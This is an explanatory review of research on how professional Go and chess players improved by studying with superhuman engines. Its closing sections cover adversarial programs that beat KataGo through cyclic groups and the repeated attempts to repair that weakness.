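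Both kinds of manager still improved on Leela at the smallest of three gaps in strength between it and Maia, but neither did at the larger two, where Leela was much stronger. A manager that could simulate how the game would continue, including Stockfish's actual replies, still found occasions when Maia's move was better. Shoresh and Loewenstein take this as evidence that a much weaker partner can offer a few valuable moves and that the difficulty is recognising them. But no real manager can look up its opponent's replies, and one that could might gain from almost any second source of moves, so the result probably overstates what a human partner could contribute.

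## How professional Go players changed after AlphaGo

Professional Go players now study with engines much stronger than themselves but play their official games without them. Their games can therefore show whether people learn from a superhuman program, but not whether people improve the program's moves.

### How KataGo scored 5.8 million moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, measured the quality of professional play from 1950 to 2021. They used KataGo, a free engine that learned by playing against itself, to score the first 60 moves of each game (30 by each player), more than 5.8 million moves in all.

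For each move, KataGo received the position the player had faced and chose a move of its own. It then estimated the player's chance of winning after its own choice and after the move the player had actually made. This took 10,000 simulated game patterns per decision, or 58 billion in all. The quality of the move, with both win rates in per cent, is

quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

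Suppose KataGo gives Black a 54% chance of winning after its own choice of move and a 50.5% chance after the move Black played. The quality of Black's move is 100 − (54 − 50.5) = 96.5. KataGo's choice would have scored 100. A losing player can also score well. If the best move gives a 20% chance of winning, a move that gives 19% scores 99.

These percentages estimate how the game would end with very strong play on both sides. Human players will make further mistakes, so their leads are less secure.

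The choice of engine matters in a comparison over 71 years because the rules changed. White receives extra points, called komi, to offset Black's advantage of moving first. A komi of 4.5 points became standard, then 5.5 and eventually 6.5 (Beheim, 2025, *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*). *PGD* (2022), a paper on a large set of professional games, recommends KataGo for analysing human games because it can adjust to different komi and rules. Earlier AlphaZero-type engines could not, so they often misjudged who was ahead.

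Shin and colleagues found that the quality of professional Go players' moves changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and other strong programs followed in 2017. Compared with each player's own earlier record, the typical move improved by 0.60 percentage points. In the invented example, that would shrink Black's loss from 3.5 points to 2.9. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) found no such jump among the best chess players when neural-network engines arrived.

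Small gains on each move add up. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a player who had improved by 0.6 percentage points per move would be roughly 18 points (30 × 0.6) better off by move 60 against an opponent who had not improved, in KataGo's estimate. In practice, most opponents had improved as well.

### Novel moves

Shin and colleagues also asked whether professionals had become more willing to depart from known sequences of moves. They define a game's novel move as the first move after which the game no longer matches any earlier game in the database. If an earlier game began with the same nine moves but none began with the same ten, the tenth move is the novel one. In more than half of games, the novel move came before move 10.

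A game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move that departs from all earlier games in the database. A game that becomes new at move 10 scores 50, and one that becomes new at move 16 scores 44. As the database grows, players have to go further to reach something new, so the score tends to fall over the years. After 2016 it jumped instead, which means that professionals were leaving known sequences earlier.

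The relation between a move's novelty and its quality also changed. The table combines the study's regression estimates, in percentage points, with the quality of other moves before 2016 set to zero.

| | Before superhuman engines | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |

Before superhuman engines, a novel move was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards the gap shrank to about 0.09 points, so novel moves were nearly as good as others, but not better.

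Shin and colleagues suggest that engines led players to explore and that exploring may have improved their decisions. But the novel moves themselves can explain very little of the improvement. They make up about one move in 60, so their additional gain of 0.515 points raises the overall average by less than 0.01 points. Any larger effect of novelty would have to be indirect, perhaps because novel moves led to positions that players then handled better. The regression does not test this, and the researchers list the causal link between engines, novelty and quality as an open question.

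### When quality rose, and for whom

DeepMind described AlphaGo's method in a 2016 article but did not release the program. Players first got a public engine at least as strong as the best professionals in February 2017, when an update to the program Leela adopted AlphaGo's approach. The draft paper *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compares professionals' play before and after that update, using 25,033 major games by 1,242 players from 2015 to 2019. The published version, *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision‐making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), reports the same main pattern from 749,190 moves. The figures below come from the draft.

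Choi and colleagues used the engine Leela Zero to calculate how far each player's win rate fell short of the best available over the first 30 moves of each game. Before the release, professionals lost an average of 2.47 percentage points per move. Afterwards they lost 0.756 points less, a reduction of about 30%, which left them about 1.7 points per move behind the engine.

This gain is slightly larger than the 0.60 points that Shin and colleagues found, but the two studies used different engines to evaluate play and looked at different parts of the game. The timing also supports a link with the release. Over the whole period before the release, quality had been rising by only about 0.007 points per quarter. Afterward, the quarterly rise was 0.116 points larger.

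Players improved partly by making fewer serious mistakes. Choi and colleagues counted a move as an error if the player's win rate dropped by at least ten percentage points from one of his moves to the next. Players made 0.15 to 0.50 fewer errors per game, and the largest single drop in a game shrank by 4 to 7 percentage points. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, said in an interview that players used to replay a game together and discuss which move had been the mistake. Now the engine shows the win rate after every move, and he considered the old discussions almost meaningless.

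The improvement was largest in the first 30 moves and shrank as Choi and colleagues included later moves in their analysis. They offer two explanations. Players have the most possible moves early in the game and are least able to calculate the consequences, so they had relied more on conventional wisdom, which had more errors for an engine to correct. Early positions also recur. Someone who plays 100 training games will see similar openings 100 times, but may see a particular middle-game position only once.

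Players under 28, the younger half of the sample, gained between 0.21 and 0.27 points more than the older half. Among three age groups, teenagers gained the most, followed by players in their twenties. Over the first 180 moves, the younger players' additional gain averaged 0.053 points per move, about two-thirds of which came from the opening. Their additional gain of 0.209 points per move in the first 30 moves contributes 0.035 to that average. The remainder implies an extra gain of only about 0.02 points per move after move 30.

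Choi and colleagues give three reasons why age might matter. Younger professionals may be more willing to risk their results on a new tool, have less invested in their own experience, and learn from the tool more easily. They took these reasons from research on other technologies and did not measure players' attitudes or hours of study. Their data show who gained more, but not which of these reasons explains the difference. In the published study, they add that players at all levels improved and that less skilled players gained more from the engines.

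### The players who could not use the engines

Any comparison of play before and after 2017 risks crediting engines with changes that had other causes. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) reduced this risk by using South Korean military service as a natural experiment, in which service, rather than the researchers, denied some players access to engines.

South Korean men must complete 18 to 24 months of military service before they turn 29. Professional Go players spend most of that time on a base, with a short leave about every other month. They can play in at most one tournament a month and have neither the time nor the computer to study with a strong engine. The researchers used the players' official service records to separate those who were serving, and so had no access to a strong engine for at least six months, from those who were not.

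The data covered 357 Korean professionals and about 1.36 million moves played between January 2014 and March 2020. The researchers compared each move with Leela Zero's choice. Players lost an average of 3.52 percentage points of win probability per move, but the median loss was only 1.68, so a minority of bad moves accounted for much of the average. The experiment used the first 50 moves by each player, or about the first 100 moves of the game. The researchers estimated a separate effect for every month in each group, controlling for lasting differences between players.

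Among players with access to engines, most monthly effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero before October 2017, when developers released Leela Zero. After that, most monthly effects were significant improvements. Among players in military service, the effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero in every month except April 2018.

The soldiers are a useful comparison because they lived through the same years as the other players. If Leela Zero just gave higher scores to the style of the late 2010s, or if a change in tournaments had made good opening moves easier to find, the soldiers' scores should have risen too. Age does not explain the difference either, because most soldiers were presumably in their twenties, and Choi and colleagues found that players in their twenties gained more than older ones.

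The article does not give the number of players in the military group. If the group was small and played few games, the estimates would be imprecise, and a real improvement might not be statistically significant. The most important test, whether the two groups differ from each other, is left to an online appendix. Soldiers also lacked training partners and tournaments as well as engines. This was equally true of players who served before 2017, so it alone cannot explain why the groups separated only after Leela Zero's release. But if civilians shared what they had learned from engines, soldiers would have missed that too. The experiment therefore measures the effect of being cut off from a Go community that used engines, which may be larger than the effect of using an engine oneself.

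Shin, Kim and Kim also conclude from the timing of the improvement that people learned from the engine's reasoning and not merely from its actions. Between AlphaGo's victory and the release of Leela Zero, professionals could see AlphaGo's moves but had to guess the reasons for them, and their play hardly improved. Leela Zero showed its candidate moves, a win rate for each, and the predicted continuation.

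Leela Zero showed players more than its chosen move, but it also let them analyze any position as often as they liked, including positions from their own games. That access might have been enough to improve their play even if the engine had shown only its move, so the evidence does not clearly separate the two effects. Choi and colleagues also date the improvement to February 2017, eight months before Leela Zero appeared. In both studies, play improved once professionals had a strong engine of their own, and watching AlphaGo had done little before then.

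### Whether players memorised openings

Shin and colleagues ran several tests of whether players had improved simply by memorising an engine's moves. About 40% of the moves in their data matched KataGo's choice. The other 60% showed a similar improvement, so players did not improve only by repeating KataGo's first choices. But a player could have memorised a move from another engine, such as Leela Zero, that KataGo rated almost as highly as its own.

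The next test looked at moves 21 to 50, because by move 21, 99% of games had departed from every earlier game in the database. The quality of play also rose in these moves. This is good evidence that the improvement didn't come from memorising whole-board positions, but weaker evidence that it didn't come from memorising parts of the board. Go players learn many standard corner sequences, called joseki, and can play one correctly even if the rest of the board is new to them.

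Shin and colleagues also looked at the moves players made immediately after their opponent first departed from the engine's choices. These replies improved too, even though a player who had memorised only the best line would no longer know what to do. Preparation could help here as well, because someone studying with an engine can try a common mistake and learn how to punish it.

They checked novelty in a similar way. A move that looks new in human games may have come from an engine the player studied with at home, so they added 600,000 moves from engine games to the database, as if played just before superhuman engines arrived. The jump in novelty remained almost the same. But at 60 moves per game, the added moves cover only about 10,000 openings, and professionals using several engines could have seen many others.

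These tests rule out the simplest form of memorisation, but they don't show whether players understood positions better or had learned many more local sequences. Positions in the middle of the game rarely repeat, so play there is more informative. Shin, Kim and Kim found that Korean professionals lost the most ground between their 31st and 60th moves. They had improved up to about their 50th move, but showed no visible gain from the 51st to the 140th. Better general judgement should have helped in those later moves too, unless the middle game is much harder to learn. Most of the demonstrated gain is therefore in knowledge of the opening and the moves that follow from it.

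### Whether they only came to agree with the judge

All of these studies use an engine to judge which moves are good. Professionals train with such engines, so copying an engine's habits, even its bad ones, would raise their scores. This may have happened, since Choi and colleagues found that professionals' moves also came to match the engine's suggestions more often.

Using KataGo to judge players who had studied with Leela Zero does not fully solve the problem. Both engines learned by playing against themselves with similar methods, so they may share errors, and attackers have since found positions that KataGo badly misjudges. The test that left out KataGo's own choices helps a little more, but it still relied on KataGo's ratings of the remaining moves.

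Game results provide a check that does not depend on an engine's evaluation. In Choi and colleagues' data, players whose first 30 moves the engine scored better were more likely to beat their human opponents. After Leela's release, younger players' chances of winning rose by about 3 percentage points relative to older players', consistent with their larger gain in move quality. Some of this rise could reflect ordinary ageing, since young professionals tend to become stronger over five years while older ones decline.

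The same check cannot work for the profession as a whole, because every game between two professionals produces one winner and one loser, however well they both play. Showing that the average player has become stronger would require games between today's professionals and those of 2015 as they were then. Without such games, the best reason to trust the engines is that they beat every professional, so imitating them is far more likely to improve a player's moves than to make them worse.

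### Whether the pool of players changed

The average could also rise if weaker professionals retired and stronger ones took their place. All three studies guard against this by comparing each player's performance at different times, so the arrival of a player who was already excellent does not count as an improvement.

This comparison does not remove the effect of growing up. A player who was 16 in 2015 would probably have been better at 20 without any engine. But if that were the main cause, young players' quality of play should already have been rising before 2017. Choi and colleagues found that the trends for the younger and older halves were similar and nearly flat until the release.

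They also compared countries. AlphaGo had played its famous matches in South Korea and China, where people searched for its name far more than in Japan. With China's search interest set at 100, South Korea's was 97 and Japan's was 5. Move quality had been similar in the three countries before Leela's release, but afterward Chinese and Korean players improved by between 0.23 and 0.32 points more than Japanese players. Japanese professionals could use Leela too, so this difference probably understates the engine's effect. Public searches are an indirect measure of how professionals trained, but a worldwide change in the player pool would not easily produce this pattern.

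A larger and better-connected profession does not seem to be enough to improve move quality either. Online play began in the early 1990s, and Beheim writes that it let players from different countries practise together and greatly enlarged their networks. Yet Shin and colleagues found that moves improved little during those years.

### What happened to opening variety

If everyone learns from the same few engines, professional Go might become more uniform. Beheim examined this using 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. He focused on Black's first move and White's reply because they largely determine which family of openings follows.

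Counting how many different pairs of moves occur would give too much weight to pairs that almost nobody plays. Beheim therefore calculated an effective number of openings:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of games that begin with opening i. If players use two openings equally often, D = 2. If they use one in 90% of games and the other in 10%, D is about 1.4. Across all four centuries, players used 256 pairs, but the effective number of pairs is 11.1.

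The variety of openings in professional Go had been shrinking long before AlphaGo. It was high in the early 1980s, fell as one opening became popular, and reached its lowest point in 2012. It rose moderately when superhuman engines arrived. The mix of openings also changed unusually fast from year to year, with a sharp peak in 2018. In the most recent years, the rate of change has returned to its level before AlphaGo.

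After 2016, players mostly changed how they continued from familiar openings, and no new family of openings appeared. Beheim calls the change incremental and contrasts it with the early twentieth century, when professionals abandoned openings that had dominated for hundreds of years and tried radically different ones. In some cases players narrowed their choices. For example, games in which both players start on the 4-4 points of neighbouring corners had many continuations during the internet years but fewer after engines arrived.

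These findings are compatible with the jump in novelty that Shin and colleagues found. They looked for the first move that made a whole sequence new, which can come at move 8 or 10. Beheim's main measure stops at move 2, and players can begin as before but still depart from known games earlier. Beheim also checked moves three to five and found the same brief disturbance and return. But Shin and colleagues' data end in 2021, so they cannot show whether novelty later subsided too.

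Beheim also considers it significant that engines trained without human games came to prefer openings that people already used. Professionals had evidently found many good first moves on their own. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of 300 years of games in which an engine similar to AlphaGo Zero agreed with human moves more and more often over time. For nearly all of that period, nobody could have been copying an engine. Agreement then rose steeply from 2017, when such an engine became public, which suggests that copying added to a convergence already under way.

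### Whether the gains lasted

The measurements of move quality end in 2019, 2020 and 2021, so they cover only the first few years of study with engines. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, October 2026) follows professional games up to 2026, but it measures style, not quality. It calculates "strategic tension", the paper's term for how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another.

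The researchers start with KataGo's prediction of who will end up controlling each point. They place a stone on a random empty point, see how the predictions change, and repeat this many times. If two groups of stones, or a group and a disputed area, tend to be affected together, they treat them as linked. They combine the strengths of all these links into one number, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that contains them. This number is low when players can deal with each part of the board separately and high when a single move can affect several parts at once.

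Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007. It started to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its earlier level. Professionals have therefore kept at least part of a more engine-like style.

Higher tension does not establish that professionals have kept their gains in quality. Random moves produce even more tension than professional play for most of the game, and beginners' games have more than masters' games. The rise in tension also began eight years before AlphaGo, so engines cannot have caused all of it. Cerioli and colleagues point out that its start coincided with early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone, but Choi and colleagues describe those programs as far weaker than professionals, so they probably didn't teach professionals much.

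The same study measured errors in positions where neither side was clearly ahead. Professionals' error rates rose steadily through the late middle game as unresolved fights accumulated, while tournament engines' rates seemed to stay low. This fits the earlier finding that players learned most about the opening. They now accept more complicated positions but still find them hard to play.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested in the laboratory whether people pass on what they learn from a program. Their 177 participants had to find a profitable eight-step route through a small network, where some of the best routes began with a large loss. Each person first watched the attempt of the player before them in a chain of eight. In half the chains, the second player was a program that was more willing than people to accept an early loss. The person directly after the program did better than the person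 in the same position in an all-human chain, but the advantage soon disappeared further down the chain because people were less likely to copy routes that began with a large loss.

Go professionals are much better placed to keep what they have learned than the study's participants, who each saw a single attempt for 15 seconds, did not know whether it came from a program, and never saw the same network again. Professionals can check every game with the engine afterwards and look up a counterintuitive move again whenever they start to doubt it.

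## Whether chess players learned from engines in the same way

Go professionals improved within a few years of getting a strong engine. Elite chess players had been studying with engines for much longer, and their play improved slowly, without a jump when neural-network engines arrived.

### Elite chess from 1985 to 2021

Bilalić and colleagues followed three groups: the 20 highest-rated players of each year, the 20 best under age 20, and the 20 best over 65. They used only tournament games at normal time limits, which gave them more than 11.6 million decisions, including the opponents' moves. They left out the first ten moves of each game, which players at this level mostly know already, and everything after move 60.

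The researchers compared each move with Stockfish 16's choice. Their main measure was accuracy, which is 100% for a player who always picks the engine's top move. They preferred it to the average loss in pawns because losing two pawns ruins a level position but hardly matters in one that is already won. They also counted how often players chose the same move as the engine.

To look for sudden improvements, the researchers used change-point analysis, which fits one model with no break to the data and others in which performance jumps or changes direction at one or more unknown dates. The method gives a probability for each possible break date. The researchers compared the models by leaving out each data point in turn and checking how well each model predicted it from the rest. They preferred a model with an extra break only if the break improved these predictions.

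The best model had one jump, at a different date for each group. The juniors' jump came around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet were spreading, and they kept improving afterwards. The seniors' jump came in the mid-2010s, but there are few data for their early years. The top 20 had no significant break in accuracy. They did have one in how often their moves matched the engine's, but it came around 1986, when engines were still too weak for them to learn much from.

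Bilalić and colleagues summarise the record as mostly steady improvement over four decades, but their curves for the top 20 are less even, with little change until the mid-1990s, a rise until the early 2010s, then a plateau and a dip in 2020 and 2021. They suggest that shorter time limits and playing from home during the pandemic may explain the dip. The share of moves matching the engine's choice grew by only about 2% between the mid-1990s and 2010, whereas an earlier study of world champions and their opponents had found an increase of more than 8%.

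Over the whole period, the top players' accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the rating of the best available engine. This is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, because game databases and internet access also grew over the same years.

Magnus Carlsen's record shows that a player can take ideas from an engine without playing more accurately. In 2019 he called AlphaZero his hero and said it had changed his style. He began giving up material more often for long-term advantages, and went unbeaten in 125 games between July 2018 and October 2020. His accuracy in those years was among the best of his career, but slightly below its peak in 2012 and 2013.

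### Why chess may differ from Go

Chess players had time to get used to superhuman engines. On the Swedish SSDF list, the best engine available to players was rated 2712 in 2002 and 2872 in 2006, so top players had been training with engines stronger than themselves for about a decade when AlphaZero appeared. Go professionals, by contrast, went from having no program worth learning from to having one that could correct the best of them within about two years. Bilalić and colleagues cite Go ratings of about 2000 for Crazy Stone, the best program before neural networks, almost 4000 for the best human, and above 5000 for the new neural network programs.

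Bilalić and colleagues also argue that the new chess engines improved too little on the old ones to matter, and they estimate the gain at less than 30 Elo points. That estimate looks too low. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, report that Stockfish 12, the first version with a neural network, gained about 130 points over version 11. They add that players had sometimes doubted the older engines' evaluations, particularly in closed positions, and that the new network removed almost all of this doubt. If so, the new engines may have helped players partly because players were more willing to follow their advice.

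Elite chess players may also have had less left to learn, since some averaged 97% accuracy over a year. Bilalić and colleagues assume that Go professionals would have scored lower before AlphaGo, since Go is the more complex game, but they knew of no comparable measurements.

Differences in study design may explain part of the contrast. The Go studies compared the same people before and after, and found the largest gains in the opening. The chess study compared each year's top 20 players, a group whose membership could change, and analyzed games only from move 11. Elite players often prepare further than that, so the study should capture some of what they learned about openings, but not improvements confined to the first ten moves. Its data also end in 2021, about a year after Stockfish 12 came out.

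### Whether weaker players gained more

If elite players had too little room to improve, weaker players should have gained more from the new engines. Ben-Moshe and Genesove looked for such a gain in 3.9 million tournament games from March 2015 to November 2023. Ratings measure players only against each other, so a gain shared by all players would not show up in them.

Researchers used draws as a measure of skill, since stronger players draw more often. Before the pandemic, two players rated 1700 drew 27% of their games, and two players rated 2300 drew 40%. The overall draw rate had stayed at about 24% for five years. From September 2021, when regular play had resumed, it was about 28%, although ratings had hardly changed. It also rose by about four percentage points in repeat games between the same two players with the same colours, so a change in who was playing does not explain the increase.

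Ben-Moshe and Genesove then asked what rating before the pandemic would have produced the results that players rated R had afterwards. This line fitted best:

earlier equivalent = 559.9 + 0.792 × R

A player rated 2000 after the pandemic got results like those of a player rated 2144 before it, an implied gain of 144 points. The implied gain is 206 points at 1700 and 82 at 2300. The researchers fitted this line to games with average ratings between 1700 and 2300. If it continued upwards, the gain would reach zero at about 2690, not far below the ratings of the players in Bilalić and colleagues' top 20. This extrapolation is consistent with the absence of a jump at the top.

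The link to engines is less certain than the rise in draws. Ben-Moshe and Genesove had no data on moves, openings or engine use, and Stockfish 12 appeared in the middle of the pandemic. Players would also draw more often if they had become more cautious or had learned safer openings, even if they were no stronger in other respects.

### Players with and without chess computers

An older difference in access to chess computers gives better evidence that machines can teach chess. Companies began selling them in Western Europe in 1977, but Soviet players could hardly get them until 1989, partly because of a Western embargo on electronics. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) compared players in the two regions from 1970 to 2000. The western group covered Western Europe as a whole, although Bilalić and colleagues describe it as West German.

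Western and Soviet players developed similarly before 1977. Western players then pulled ahead, and the difference disappeared after 1989, when Soviet players could buy chess computers too. Gaessler and Piezunka estimate that access raised a player's rating by about 11 Elo points. Between two otherwise equal players, that raises the expected score from 50 to 51.6 points in 100 games. The benefit to those who used a chess computer was probably larger, because the researchers knew only which region a player lived in and had to count everyone there as having access. They also estimated an improvement in move quality, measured with Stockfish, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

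A comparison of whole regions could pick up many other changes of those decades. Gaessler and Piezunka therefore also compared players within each region and found gains mainly among those weaker than the best chess computer on sale at the time. They repeated the analysis as if the machines had been 250 or 500 points stronger. The effect shrank and often became indistinguishable from zero, as one would expect if the machines' real strength mattered. The machines' limited strength also explains why the best players saw little benefit before the 1990s.

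Players with fewer chess events in their country, and so fewer human opponents, gained more from training with machines. But players who trained this way were worse at exploiting an opponent's blunder. Gaessler and Piezunka think this is because a chess computer does not get tired or lose concentration, so its users had less practice at noticing and punishing such mistakes. This matters for measures of move quality, because a player's moves can come closer to an engine's without an equal improvement in results against people.

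How players use an engine may matter as much as whether they have one. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) reports that, in a sample of 3,000 Lichess players, those who had analysed more of their lost games against bots later played somewhat better against humans. Analysing wins had no such association. The link with losses was statistically significant only when the model included analysis of both wins and losses. Players also chose which games to analyse, so those who studied their losses may simply have been more serious about improving.

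### Teaching grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero

An engine's evaluation is hard to learn from because it assumes the player will find the right moves afterwards. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that such evaluations often have limited practical value for people. A player who sees that a move is worth half a pawn still has to work out the idea behind it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to some of the world's best players.

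When AlphaZero's network evaluates a position, each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. A position's score for that concept is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight.

The researchers wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training, so they picked positions where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. For each position, AlphaZero's search produced a best continuation and others that it rated lower. The researchers looked for weights on AlphaZero's activations that gave the best continuation a higher score than the others at every step. For plans meant to prevent something, they reversed this condition. They also kept the total size of the weights as small as possible, which set most of them to zero and tied the concept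 to relatively few activations.

This produced far too many candidates, some of them already familiar to people and others useful in only a single position. The researchers filtered them in two stages:

- **Teachability.** An earlier version of AlphaZero served as the student. It had to disagree with the finished program on more than 80% of the test positions for the concept, so that it had something to learn. The researchers trained it on some example positions and tested it on others. To count as teachable, a concept had to help the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
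- **Novelty.** The researchers tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns of activations in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match, however many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

The novelty test compares activations inside AlphaZero's network, so it cannot establish that no human knows the idea. In one example, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5 so that Black will chase it away with a pawn, then retreats it to e3. The grandmaster who saw this position had moved the bishop straight to e3. Provoking a pawn move like this is a familiar idea, but here the pawn's new position weakens Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. The sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

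Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
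|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The article reports a gain of 6 points for the fourth grandmaster, but the counts give 9. Across the 13 concepts, the grandmasters did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two, solving an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which also looks wrong, because with that split the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. This is still fairly good evidence that scores rose, but much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

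It is less clear why the grandmasters' scores rose. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. The grandmasters may also have learned only that the obvious move was usually wrong and to look for something strange. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who search for unusual ideas all the time.

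The researchers could have tested this explanation with a control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before attempting the same final puzzles. They made this comparison for the student program, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions, but not for the grandmasters. With only four people, each studying different concepts, the experiment shows that top players can come to choose AlphaZero's moves more often after seeing a few examples. It does not show that they learned the particular concepts, would remember them a month later, or would win more games.

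### Whether players came closer to the engines

In 1985 the best human was still stronger than any engine. Garry Kasparov was rated 2720, a level that SSDF's best engine reached only around 2002. Carlsen later raised the human record to 2882 and is now rated 2804. *Chess_db* (2026) estimates Stockfish's rating at 3645 in games at classical time limits, 841 points above Carlsen's. Human and engine ratings are on different scales, so this difference is unreliable, but even an error of 300 points would leave Stockfish more than 500 points ahead.

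Ratings could miss an improvement that all players shared, so move quality is better evidence. Bilalić and colleagues judged every year's games with the same version of Stockfish. The top 20 players came slightly closer to the engine's play between the mid-1990s and the early 2010s, then stopped improving. Stockfish's developers claimed a gain of 400 rating points or more between versions 7 and 14, which suggests that engines kept improving. Today's elite players therefore choose better moves than elite players did in 1985, but are much further behind the best engine of their own time.

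Players below the elite may have gained the equivalent of 80 to 200 rating points since 2020, if Ben-Moshe and Genesove interpret the draws correctly. These points are on the human rating scale, so one cannot subtract them from the engines' gains over the same years.

The Go studies also measured play against a single fixed engine. Go professionals came much closer to that engine in the opening than elite chess players did to theirs, though they remained well behind it. This measurement cannot show whether the professionals kept up with later engines.

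## Errors that superhuman engines still make

*Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) reports that LeelaKnightOdds, a chess engine tuned to start without one of its knights, beat the leading grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura 14–2 in online blitz games. Such results show how well an engine plays on average, but researchers have still found gross errors in particular kinds of position, in both Go and chess.

### How a weak program beat KataGo

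In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine. Like any player, the program could only place stones or pass. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the numbers inside the network. KataGo stayed fixed throughout, so it could not adapt.

The attacking program learned by playing against KataGo rather than itself, and it trained only on its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It started with random play, so the researchers first matched it against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

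Their first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, because KataGo passed while behind on points. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and trained a new attacker against this version. The new attacker found a different weakness, which also worked against the normal KataGo:

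| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above about 128 visits per move, where a visit is one step of the search. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

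The attacker is a poor Go player. It reached only about 17 kyu, a novice's level, in more than 2,300 games on a public server, and a novice on the research team beat it. Its 97.3% score against KataGo implies a rating about 620 points higher than KataGo's, yet KataGo would easily beat the novice. A single rating for each player cannot represent this cycle of wins.

### The groups KataGo misjudges

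Connected stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent captures by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The attacker first places some stones that look lost. KataGo surrounds them with stones that join into a closed loop, which researchers call a cyclic group. The attacker then surrounds the loop from outside and captures it. KataGo could prevent this by capturing the stones inside the loop first.

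In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, the attacker began placing the inner stones on move 20 and started the encirclement on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its group with a simple move that they think even someone with a few months' experience might have found. In such games, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

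KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspects that the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a loop, the information would come round again, so the network would count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the group as very safe. An experiment supports the claim that the loop matters. When the researchers changed the colour of one stone to break the loop, many versions of KataGo evaluated the position very differently, although the best move and the safety of every group were the same.

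More search helps, but not reliably. In eight of ten positions that KataGo had misplayed with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move with 500,000 visits. But the attacker had also trained against deeper searches, and the traps it set for them took longer to complete. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

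People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on the KGS server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat virtually anyone.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

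In December 2022 Wu began using positions with cyclic groups to start 0.08% of KataGo's training games. By May 2023 the original attacker no longer won any games against KataGo with a normal amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the repaired network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. They trained new attackers against each repaired network, with these results:

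| Repair | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, network of December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| The same, network of May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 59% | 42% |
| A different type of network | Not reported | 78% |

In the nine-round repair, the researchers repeatedly trained an attacker and then retrained KataGo against it. The final network beat all the earlier attackers but not the next one. The repair also made the network weaker at normal Go, where the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games with equal search.

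The different type of network was a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's usual network combines information from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this caused the errors. The transformer also lost, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because an engine that plays only itself may never have to learn to handle positions it rarely creates.

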